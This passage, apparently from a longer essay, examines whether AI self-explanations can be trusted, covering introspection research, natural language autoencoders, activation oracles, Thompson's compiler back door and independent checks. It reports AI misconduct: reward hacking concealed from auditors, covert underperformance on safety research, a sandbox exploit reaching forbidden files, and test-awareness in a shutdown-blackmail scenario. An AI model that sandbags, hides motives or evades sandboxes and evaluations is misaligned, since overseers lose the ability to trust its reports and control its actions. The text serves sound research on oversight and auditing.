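Training has produced more encouraging results. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports that tens of thousands of examples were enough to teach models to describe what their features encode, how parts of their computation affect one another, and which input words influenced an output. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even when the other model was considerably more capable, which is evidence that trained models have privileged access to their own workings. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change their behaviour. The models improved even on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data, though Karvonen and colleagues do not claim that this involves introspection.

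Training also creates a difficulty, because it changes the model that the explanations are about. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) recorded how Qwen3-8B's answers changed when they removed a hint, then trained it to describe those changes. By the end of training, some of the records no longer matched its behaviour. In those cases, its explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time, even though it had been trained on the old records. The figure was 82% for moral judgments about stories from Reddit and 63% for decisions to refuse a request.

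This worked only when the training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Without that restraint, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new. Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one prompt to another and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects were strongly correlated (0.89, compared with 0.53 without the restraint), which suggests that the model used much of the same computation for the answer and the explanation.

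A model can give accurate self-reports even without being trained to give them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to make choices for fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had random hidden preferences about things like price and noise, so the model could not guess these preferences from common sense. Early in training, the model already chose well, but the preferences it reported correlated at only 0.25 with those its choices revealed. Later in training, the correlation was 0.83.

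Atkinson and colleagues then made 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported their preferences. They measured which parts of each model mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap between the two, the average was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the others. An examiner might therefore be able to spot a report that isn't grounded in how the model chooses, without understanding what the report says. So far, this has worked only for simple preferences that the researchers had put into the models.

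Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, show why accuracy alone is not enough to trust a model's report about itself. They trained small models to report a single internal number, such as the activation of one artificial neuron. On new text, the reports were close to the true values. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value while the model was running, most of the reports did not change to match. The models had learned to infer the number from other signals that usually accompany it, which the researchers call causal bypass.

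To correct it, Tang and colleagues also overwrote the value with random numbers during training and taught the models to report those numbers. This removed most of the bypass, and the reports also became more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The skill did not extend to neurons or layers left out of the training, so each new part of the model needed its own examples. One neuron's activation is also much simpler to report than the reason for a medical recommendation, and nobody can overwrite a reason as precisely.

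### What a judge may infer

A judge here is anyone who has to decide how much to trust a model's explanation of itself. Most of these tests examine how a model generally behaves, so they provide direct evidence about the kind of explanation it writes but only indirect evidence about any particular explanation.

| Test | If the model passes | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Its account mentions a hint that changed the answer | It tends to disclose influences like that one. It may still leave out others. | If an explanation leaves out a factor, that is no evidence that the factor played no part. |
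| Its report stays the same when only the wording changes | The report does not merely echo the wording tested. It may still be wrong. | The report is not evidence of how the task is going, even if it describes some internal state truthfully. |
| Its report changes when an experimenter changes the internal state | The report depends on that kind of state, at least under test conditions. | Even an accurate report may be a good guess, and may go wrong when the model behaves unusually. |
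| It describes itself better than an outside observer can | Asking the model may produce information that its text and behaviour do not reveal. | Another model's guess is worth about as much as the self-explanation. |

A judge should also ask how closely the test resembled the case being judged. If a vendor shows that its model mentions 90% of the hints in users' messages, that is little evidence about an agent that picks up hints from email. A result for last year's version of a model may not hold for this year's.

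The judge can test a model's explanation of a particular decision by checking what it implies. If a bank's model wrote that it refused an applicant because of two missed payments, the bank can delete those payments from a copy of the file and run the same version of the model on it several times. If the model now approves the loan, the payments mattered. If it still refuses, the payments may have played no part, or the explanation may have left out another reason that was sufficient by itself. In either case, the applicant knows that clearing up the missed payments would not have been enough. An applicant who suspects that her age counted against her has to ask for a separate test, because the explanation could be right about the payments and still omit her age.

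A judge who has only the text can still assess whether its reasons are good. That may be enough for a doctor to decide whether the patient should take the tablet, but it won't show whether the chatbot would have recommended that tablet without the manufacturer's line in its instructions.

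## Judging a description of internal states written by a copy of the model

A model's explanation of itself comes from the same process as the rest of its output, so an auditor may prefer to read the model's activations instead. Ferrara's experiment with altered computations showed that activations can hold information missing from the model's explanation. But an activation is a list of thousands of numbers that must be translated into words. The newest methods do this with a copy of the model under examination, retrained to write descriptions in English.

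### Changing a state and watching the output

Researchers can test a claim about an internal state by changing that state. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) takes its benchmark for such tests from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). In the earlier study, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". This suggested that the model had gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. But it might have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, in which case the Texas feature would have played no part. To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

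Under the intervention standard, researchers form a hypothesis about what a state does, predict how changing the state should change the output, and then change it and check. Swapping the 6-and-9 feature, which turned 1995 into 1998, was a test of this kind. Even a convincing hypothesis can fail such a test, because researchers judge it by the model's output.

The tests take a lot of work. Researchers can't read features directly from a large model, so they first train what *Circuit Tracing* calls a "replacement model", in which more readable components imitate parts of the original. They use it to draw an attribution graph, a map of which features influence which. The graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the same outputs by different steps. Šekrst and Geld point out that the Dallas test reduces this worry, because the original model gave the answer "Sacramento", but doesn't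 remove it, because the features belong to the replacement model. Anthropic's researchers also needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, so nobody could check every answer of a widely used chatbot this way.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow code. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced one whose code is English text. Its two parts both start as copies of the target model, which is the model they are meant to explain. The verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. They work as follows:

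1. The target model reads a text, and software saves its activation, h, at one token and one layer.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a list of numbers. Software inserts h, rescaled, where one of the prompt's tokens would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets.
3. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer h came from, reads only those snippets. A simple learned formula converts its activation at the last token into an estimate, ĥ.
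4. Training compares ĥ with h and adjusts both copies to bring them closer.

The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between the two:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report it as the fraction of variance explained, which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstructor's error is 3, the score is 0.7.

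Plain copies of the target model don't work, because a language model has never received one of its own intermediate activations in place of a word, and it outputs nonsense when it does. The researchers therefore gave both parts preliminary training. They cut text snippets off at random points and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to list what a language model must be "thinking about" at each cut. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude was given only the text, not the activations, so its summaries were guesses. After this stage, the fraction of variance explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

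In the main stage of training, the verbalizer writes its own descriptions and receives a higher reward the closer the reconstructor's output is to h. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting style helps keep the text readable. The score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models studied.

This procedure doesn't reward true descriptions or require readable ones, so the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor was apparently relying on the words' ordinary meanings.

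The method takes less human effort than an attribution graph, but it takes a lot of computing. Training on the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 processors, not counting the warm start. The verbalizer writes up to 500 tokens about each token it examines, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

### Findings that other methods confirmed

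Anthropic used these descriptions when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One answered in Russian after the user mentioned vodka, which looked like the cue. But descriptions of tokens before that word already referred to Russian, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the answer long before the model began writing it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

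Opus 4.6 also sometimes ignored the results of its tools. The researchers gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then gone back to that number. An attribution graph supported this, since features for "ends in 91" outweighed a feature for "ends in 92". Some descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues inferred that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The graph doesn't confirm that inference, only where the number came from.

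In another test, the researchers edited a description to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The descriptions at the line break already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and used "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse. (Slightly humorous context intended)".

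In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested the method on models that other researchers had trained to hide a word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered model and gave the difference to the verbalizer, which named the secret word for most of the altered models. They also tried sums such as "king − man + woman", where the expected word is "queen". At the best position, the descriptions named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted word. The verbalizer's training included no such sums, so its text must depend in an orderly way on the numbers it receives.

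A harder test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit supposed errors in the program that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor with access to the descriptions discovered this motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts, without seeing the training data that produced it. But with other tools, the auditor succeeded in less than 3% of attempts.

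### How much of the text is false

The descriptions also contain many false claims. In the rhyme experiment, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model compare the claims in each description with the text that the target model had read. For Opus 4.6, the text supported about 64% of claims about its theme, but only 28% of claims that named a person or other entity and 24% of claims about finer details. False claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the passage did not mention.

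Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. All these figures concern claims about the text. The error rate for claims about what the model was "thinking" is unknown, because nobody can look that up.

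Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found higher rates of confabulation in the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. The descriptions were still informative enough that a model that saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

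The two groups found different effects of training, though neither found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that false claims and badly written passages became more common as reconstruction improved. The groups used different models and scoring, which may explain the different results.

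Lek and colleagues think the reward is partly to blame, because it scores only the reconstructor's single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that narrows it to "north or south" is useful, but those two directions average to zero, just as all four do, so the best guess stays the same and the description gets no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy points north-east, "north or south" rules out east, so the description gets a reward.

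Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information with less confabulation. The share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 78% to 61% for Gemma-3-12B. An auditor would still have to assume that any given claim was probably wrong.

### Starting from false statements

If the warm start consists of Claude's guesses, the finished descriptions might just restate them. Lek and colleagues cite an experiment that tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by altering the guesses. The experimenters first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. The verbalizer learned to repeat it but dropped it within the first 100 steps of the main training, so training can remove an irrelevant bias, presumably because a sentence that is always the same gives the reconstructor no information.

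They then asked Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After the warm start, the autoencoder trained on these false summaries explained 0.33 of the variance, compared with 0.61 for one trained on ordinary summaries. By the end of training, the scores were 0.68 and 0.70. Yet only 0.7% of the claims from the autoencoder that started with false summaries were true of the text. For the one that started with ordinary summaries, the figure was 7.6%, down from 21% before the main training began.

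Part of the explanation is that the false summaries contained some accurate information. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last token contributes most to reconstruction. Deleting the other two paragraphs made little difference. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraphs about the last token reached 0.67. The false statements may also have varied consistently with the text, which would have let the reconstructor learn what each kind of falsehood usually accompanied.

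Qwen2.5-7B is a small and fairly old model, and the experimenters used a fifth of the usual training documents. Even their ordinary autoencoder produced much less accurate descriptions than the one for Opus 4.6, so the 0.7% figure is a poor guide to Anthropic's own audits. But this one example shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well from descriptions that are almost entirely false. A high fraction of variance explained therefore doesn't prove that a vendor's descriptions are accurate.

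### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld explain why a description's score may not reflect whether it is true. To reconstruct an activation, a text has to distinguish it from other activations, but it doesn't have to describe what the activation does. Their example is a description that lists words which activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then says the state's purpose is to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough for the reconstruction. If someone replaced the purpose with a false one, such as estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction. An intervention could distinguish the two versions, because suppressing the state should make the model blunter if the state softens bad news.

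The same is true of Texas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify it, but only the first gives any hint of how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that the two phrases would not produce exactly the same reconstruction in practice, but they argue that nothing in the scoring would favour the more explanatory one.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested part of this argument on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The test used the reconstructor to pick which of two descriptions belonged to an activation, based on which gave the closer reconstruction. This method picked correctly in all 320 comparisons when the wrong description came from a different conversation, but only 60.2% of the time when the wrong description was the right one with a single claim changed. The margin of error for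 that result includes 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

In one conversation, the description correctly referred to trademark compliance, and the altered copy replaced "trademark" with "copyright". On average, changes like this increased the reconstruction error, measured as an angle, by 0.06 degrees. Light rewording that kept every claim intact increased it by 1.78 degrees. The reconstructor was therefore more sensitive to rewording than to replacing a true claim with a false one.

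The experiment probably understates how well the reconstructor can judge claims, because Denamganaï had to assume that the verbalizer's original description was true. Lek and colleagues found that about nine in ten claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder lacked support or contradicted the text. Many comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, where no judge could do better than chance. All the claims were also about the conversation, so an auditor could check them by reading it. Nobody knows whether the reconstructor would do better or worse with claims about what a model intends.

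One experiment looks like a counterexample to Šekrst and Geld. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but put a formula in its instructions that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the copy's descriptions of the model's internal states so that even numbers were "penalised" instead of "rewarded", and added the resulting difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention any particular number, so it can't have worked just by making a certain word more likely. The researchers conclude that the descriptions had captured what the model believed about the reward.

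Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affected the choice but not that it was a belief. It could equally have been a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards one kind of answer. This seems right, but an auditor who only wants to know whether the reward influenced the answer can ignore the distinction. The effect's fragility is a bigger problem. The researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service, and small changes to the prompt altered it.

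The distinction matters more when the question is whether a model detects that it is being tested, because a model that recognises a safety test may behave well only for the test. In one such test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. It didn't, and its reasoning showed no sign of suspicion, but a description of its internal states written by a copy of the model included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic reports similar signs in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations.

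Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect that belief. The model showed signs of suspicion more often when they pushed its activations towards a pattern associated with being tested, and less often when they pushed the other way. These signs also tended to be rarer when the researchers rewrote the prompts to look more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that merely registered artificial wording would respond in the same way. The experiments therefore support the claim that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use, but they don't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

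### Asking an activation oracle

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An auditor can ask it, for example, whether the target model is hiding something, instead of waiting for that to come up in a description. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) examines oracles that are again the same model as the target, apart from a small set of added parameters in each. Software rescales the target's activations and adds them to the oracle's own while the oracle reads the question.

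A question can cause errors because it gives the oracle material for an invented answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles and found that a simple rewording of a question could shift their scores by 10%. They also found that invented answers to questions were harder to spot than invented claims in unprompted descriptions.

An auditor would therefore want a measure of the oracle's confidence. Torrielli and colleagues compared several such measures using target models trained to hide one of 20 secret words, which the oracle had to name. They used 6,000 samples for each combination of method and oracle. The table gives the range across four oracles for three of these methods. The last column is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence score than an incorrect one, so a useless method would score about 50%.

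| Source of the confidence score | Correct answers | Correct answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle states a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 40–53% |
| The auditor asks 20 times and counts how often the answers agree | 22–43% | 72–89% |
| Software scores each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 92–96% |

The confidence that the oracles stated did not reliably show whether their answers were right. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong. In one pair of samples where the secret word was "blue", the oracle stated 100% for both a right and a wrong answer. When agreement was counted over 20 attempts instead, the right answer scored 75% and the wrong one 10%.

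Scoring a list of possible words worked best because it stopped the oracle from giving generic answers such as "secret" or "password". But an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list. Torrielli and colleagues recommend repeated sampling in that situation, so that the auditor can first check the answers most likely to be right. Agreement among the samples only suggests which answers to check first, since an oracle can repeat the same mistake 20 times.

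### The developers' reply and the regress

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed natural language autoencoders, advise auditors to use the descriptions to form hypotheses, to look for themes that recur across several tokens, and to confirm important findings by other means. Anthropic gives much the same advice in its public announcement, but subtitles it "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has heard this kind of language will treat a description as testimony, or the absence of an incriminating description as proof of innocence.

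Following the advice means accepting most of premise 4 of the argument against complete disclosure, which is that a report from a copy of a system gives people no good reason to believe it. The premise is slightly too strong, because if recurring claims about themes have usually been right, an auditor has some reason to believe the next one. But that track record covers only the kinds of claim that somebody has checked.

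The developers also concede that the verbalizer is a black box, because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular sentence, or whether the verbalizer added an inference. A second autoencoder could describe the first verbalizer's activations, but its own verbalizer would be just as opaque, which is the regress of explainers. The developers avoid this regress by leaving the verbalizer unexplained and checking its claims by other means. The person who found the faulty training examples did not need to know how the verbalizer produced the word "Russian". Premise 5, which requires a complete account of any separate explainer, rules out this kind of check for no good reason.

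The verbalizer describes a stored activation of the target model and not its own work, so self-inclusion causes no difficulty here. But because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, it may also be unable to express what the target can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which other methods might detect even if the model could not express it. They are more hopeful about deception, because a verbalizer is rewarded for encoding the activation as fully as possible and so may report honestly even if the target would lie. The audit of the altered Haiku model supports this a little, since that verbalizer started as a copy of a model trained to conceal its motive and still sometimes revealed it.

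The strongest objection to the advice is that it works best for claims auditors can check, which is where they need it least. Šekrst and Geld point out that researchers can confirm a hypothesis about a rhyme or a language switch, but have no evidence against which to check a claim that a model in public use has a hidden goal. They recommend that auditors report the error rate for claims they can check, and separate the words that identify a state from those that describe what it does. Any claim about what a state does should count as a hypothesis until it passes an intervention test.

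The rhyme experiment also suggests an easier way to run such tests. An auditor would change the claim, for example from "hiding the error" to "reporting the error", and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score is not evidence for the claim. If it changes, the auditor can add the difference to the target's activation and see whether the model starts to report errors. If it does, that would be good evidence that the state matters, because the result comes from the target's own behaviour, even though the reconstructor is a copy of the target. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the claim might be false or the reconstructor might have translated it badly, and the rhyme edit failed about half the time.

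## Finding a check the system did not produce

An independent check tests an account without relying on the honesty or correctness of whatever produced it. Under premise 5 of the argument against complete disclosure, people need a complete account of any separate explainer before they may believe that explainer, which rules out independent checks. Whether the regress can stop depends on whether such checks exist and on what people must still trust when they use one. Programmers have worked on this problem since the 1970s with programs far simpler than language models.

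### A compiler that hides its own fault

People write programs as source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler is a program that translates source code into an executable, the long string of numbers that a processor runs. Hardly anyone reads executables, so an auditor reads the source code as an account of what the executable does and assumes that the compiler translated it accurately.

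But a compiler is also a program with source code, and programmers usually compile each new version with the previous one. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how a fault can survive this process without appearing in any source code.

The lecture starts with a harmless case. Suppose programmers want their compiler to accept a new abbreviation for character number 11. They first have to write 11 into the compiler's source. After compiling and installing that version, they can replace the number with the abbreviation, because the installed compiler can already translate it. Every later version gets the number from the version before it, although the number no longer appears in the source.

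Thompson used the same route for a back door:

1. Add an instruction to the compiler's source: when translating the program that checks passwords, insert code that also accepts one particular password of Thompson's.
2. Add a second instruction: when translating the compiler itself, insert both instructions. The inserted code has to contain a copy of itself, which is possible for the same reason that a program can print its own text.
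3. Compile this source, install the result as the official compiler, and delete both instructions from the source.

The source code of the compiler and the password program is now clean. Anyone who recompiles the compiler from that source still gets a corrupted one, because the installed compiler puts both instructions back.

*Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (Cox, 2023) describes how Cox obtained the original code from Thompson and ran it on an emulator of a 1970s Unix system. The code is 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script. The unmodified compiler was 10,724 bytes and the corrupted one 12,918. Cox installed the corrupted compiler, rebuilt it and the password program from clean source, and could then log in as the system's administrator with Thompson's password.

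An auditor might use a disassembler, a program that prints an executable's instructions in readable form, to examine the executable instead of the source. But if the disassembler was compiled with the corrupted compiler, a third hidden instruction could make it leave out the suspicious parts. The lecture's moral is that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Thompson notes that any program that handles other programs could carry such a fault, down to the microcode inside the processor, where it would be almost impossible to detect.

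Thompson had hidden the fault from anyone reading the source, but it could still be noticed from the size of the file. Another group at Bell Labs copied the corrupted compiler in the 1970s and saw that it grew by a byte each time it compiled itself, because of a bug in the self-copying part. The group eventually broke the copying mechanism, apparently without finding out what it was for.

### Compiling twice

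People long assumed that nobody could counter this attack. Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, presents a method that does. In the simplest case, the auditor has a suspect compiler A, its source code s, and a second compiler T from somewhere else that can translate the same language. The auditor then takes three steps:

1. Compile s with T, which gives a new compiler, X. Its numbers will differ from A's, because two compilers rarely translate a text in the same way, but it should behave as s prescribes.
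2. Compile s again, this time with X, which gives Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If A has no hidden instructions, it came from translating s with a compiler that behaves as s specifies. Y did too, so the two should be identical. If A does have hidden instructions, Y will lack them, because T didn't put them into X, the compiler that produced Y. With Thompson's compiler, a clean T should lead to the 10,724-byte file, which doesn't match the installed 12,918-byte file. If a different compiler originally produced A, the auditor uses that compiler's source in the first step.

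Wheeler proved formally that, under certain assumptions, a match means A corresponds to its source. He tried the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler and GCC, a large compiler widely used in industry.

The check assumes that the compiler that produced A always gives the same output for the same input. Otherwise a mismatch may have a harmless cause. Two copies of Cox's corrupted compiler differed in six bytes at first, only because each file contained the name of its source file. T must also be able to compile the source and must contain no hidden code that would affect this job. It can be slow, lack most features, produce code for another type of processor, or even be malicious in other ways. The auditor can choose T after the attack or write it specially, so an attacker would have to corrupt compilers without knowing which one the auditor will use.

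A match doesn't prove that A is harmless. In 2016 people discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding usage-tracking calls to the programs it compiled. Wheeler points out that double compilation would not typically catch that, because a match only shows that the source is a faithful account of the executable. Somebody still has to read the source. The check also doesn't cover the processor, and comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files.

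### Why common origin does the damage

Thompson's trick relies on a program that copies itself, but Wheeler's method suggests that self-reference is not the problem. In the method's second step, X compiles the source that X came from, as uncorrupted compilers routinely do, and this does no harm. The password program neither compiles nor describes itself, yet it ended up with a back door because the corrupted compiler produced it.

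If T's supplier had built it years ago with a corrupted copy of A, and the hidden code had recognised T's source and spread to T as well, the auditor might follow the same three steps and still find a perfect match. As Cox notes, matching results mean that the two compilers are either both clean or both corrupted in the same way. The first explanation is more likely because different people wrote the two compilers.

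Self-reference does affect how long the fault lasts. Without the self-copying instruction, the back door would have disappeared the first time somebody rebuilt the compiler from clean source. Go's developers avoid this danger by building each version of the Go compiler with an earlier release, going back to one written in C. No step requires the compiler to compile itself, so a hidden instruction can't persist through self-compilation. They still have to trust the C compiler used to build the first release in the chain, but anyone who repeats the process can choose a different one.

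Separate origins are harder to find among language models. Different companies train their models on much of the same text, so a second company's model may share the first one's mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Wheeler's method can work even if compiler T has many bugs, because an unrelated bug is unlikely to produce a perfect match. Agreement between two models on a multiple-choice answer is much weaker evidence than such a match.

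### Models that help to test themselves

AI developers now face a version of Thompson's problem, because a model may have partly written the programs that test it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude writes a large majority of the company's production code. Neither figure is specific to the code that sets tasks for a model, runs it and marks its answers.

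In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic states that its staff used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, could influence the system meant to measure it, and that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

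Anthropic did not think this was a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It considered dangerous, coherent misaligned goals unlikely under its current training, and it had found no evidence of them. The second reason depends on the quality of its tests. If some of the test results passed through infrastructure that the model had helped to repair, they can't also show that the repairs were sound. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who objected to Opus 4.6 and other Claude models doing so much of the evaluation.

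The comparison with Thompson has limits, because he planted his back door on purpose and nobody has shown that Claude altered a test in its own favour. But when the same system writes a program and its test, the test can miss an error without any bad intent. Suppose a model wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year. It writes a calendar program with that error, then writes a test that requires the program to accept 29 February 2100, so the program passes. A person who wrote the test from an almanac would have caught the mistake.

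Developers can't assume a model has good intent either. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it.

Later system cards give more reason to want outside checks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that external evaluators, not the company's internal evaluations, caught several recent incidents. In one, which Anthropic rated low in severity, an outside partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, a closed test environment, to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic's own automated audit had thin coverage of very long tasks and of several models working together. After disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity tests, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment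 from "very low" to "low".

Models also help to judge the results. The same card has a section titled "Claude's review of this assessment". *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the assessment of the next version, Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each test transcript, and a judge, apparently another model, scored it. In 43% of transcripts, the judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. This result is unflattering, so the judge evidently did not always hide the model's faults. It could still have missed the same things as the model it was judging.

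Outside testers make mistakes too, and the developer's own software can cause them. Gray Swan, a company that tests how well models resist malicious instructions hidden in emails or files, found an error in results it had supplied for earlier system cards. It had labelled some runs "without thinking", but the models had been able to reason before answering because Anthropic, their developer, had changed a default setting in its software.

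Wheeler's approach could work for part of this testing. People who hadn't used the model could write a second marking program from a plain description of the test, then run both programs on the same saved answers. They could also include answers they know are wrong. Marking by fixed rules is deterministic, so the two programs' scores should match exactly, and a person can read any answer where they differ. Comparing scores would work less well when the marker is a language model, since two careful judges can disagree about an essay. Someone also has to want the check done. According to The Next Web, a trust that helps govern Anthropic can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but has not asked for one.

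### Proofs that a small program can check

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but checking that 83 × 97 is 8,051 takes a minute. The check works the same way whether the numbers came from a mathematician, a language model or a known liar.

Mathematical proofs can work in the same way if they are formalised, which means rewritten in a language such as Lean, with every step spelled out so that a computer can check it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

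Lean separates finding a formal proof from checking it, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. Large, complicated programs, including language models, search for a proof and assemble it. The result must be reduced to steps that each apply one of a small number of basic rules. A program called the kernel, which is only several thousand lines long, then checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. A mistake in the search software may waste time, but it can't make the kernel accept an invalid step. Programmers have also written separate checkers in other languages and can run the same proof through several of them, much as Wheeler's auditor uses a second compiler.

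Premise 5 leaves out this kind of check. Nobody has a complete account of how Claude writes a formal proof, but we don't need one to believe the proof. The regress stops at the proof checker's kernel because a competent programmer can read it.

People still have to trust the kernel, the compiler that translated it, and the computer that runs it, so Thompson's problem never fully goes away. They also have to accept the axioms, the statements that a proof assumes. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, which helps because an unnoticed false axiom could be used to prove anything.

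The most important thing the check does not cover is the statement being proved, so the reader has to check that separately. This is easy for the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement is one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Many other theorems take more work, because their statements use terms whose definitions the reader also has to check.
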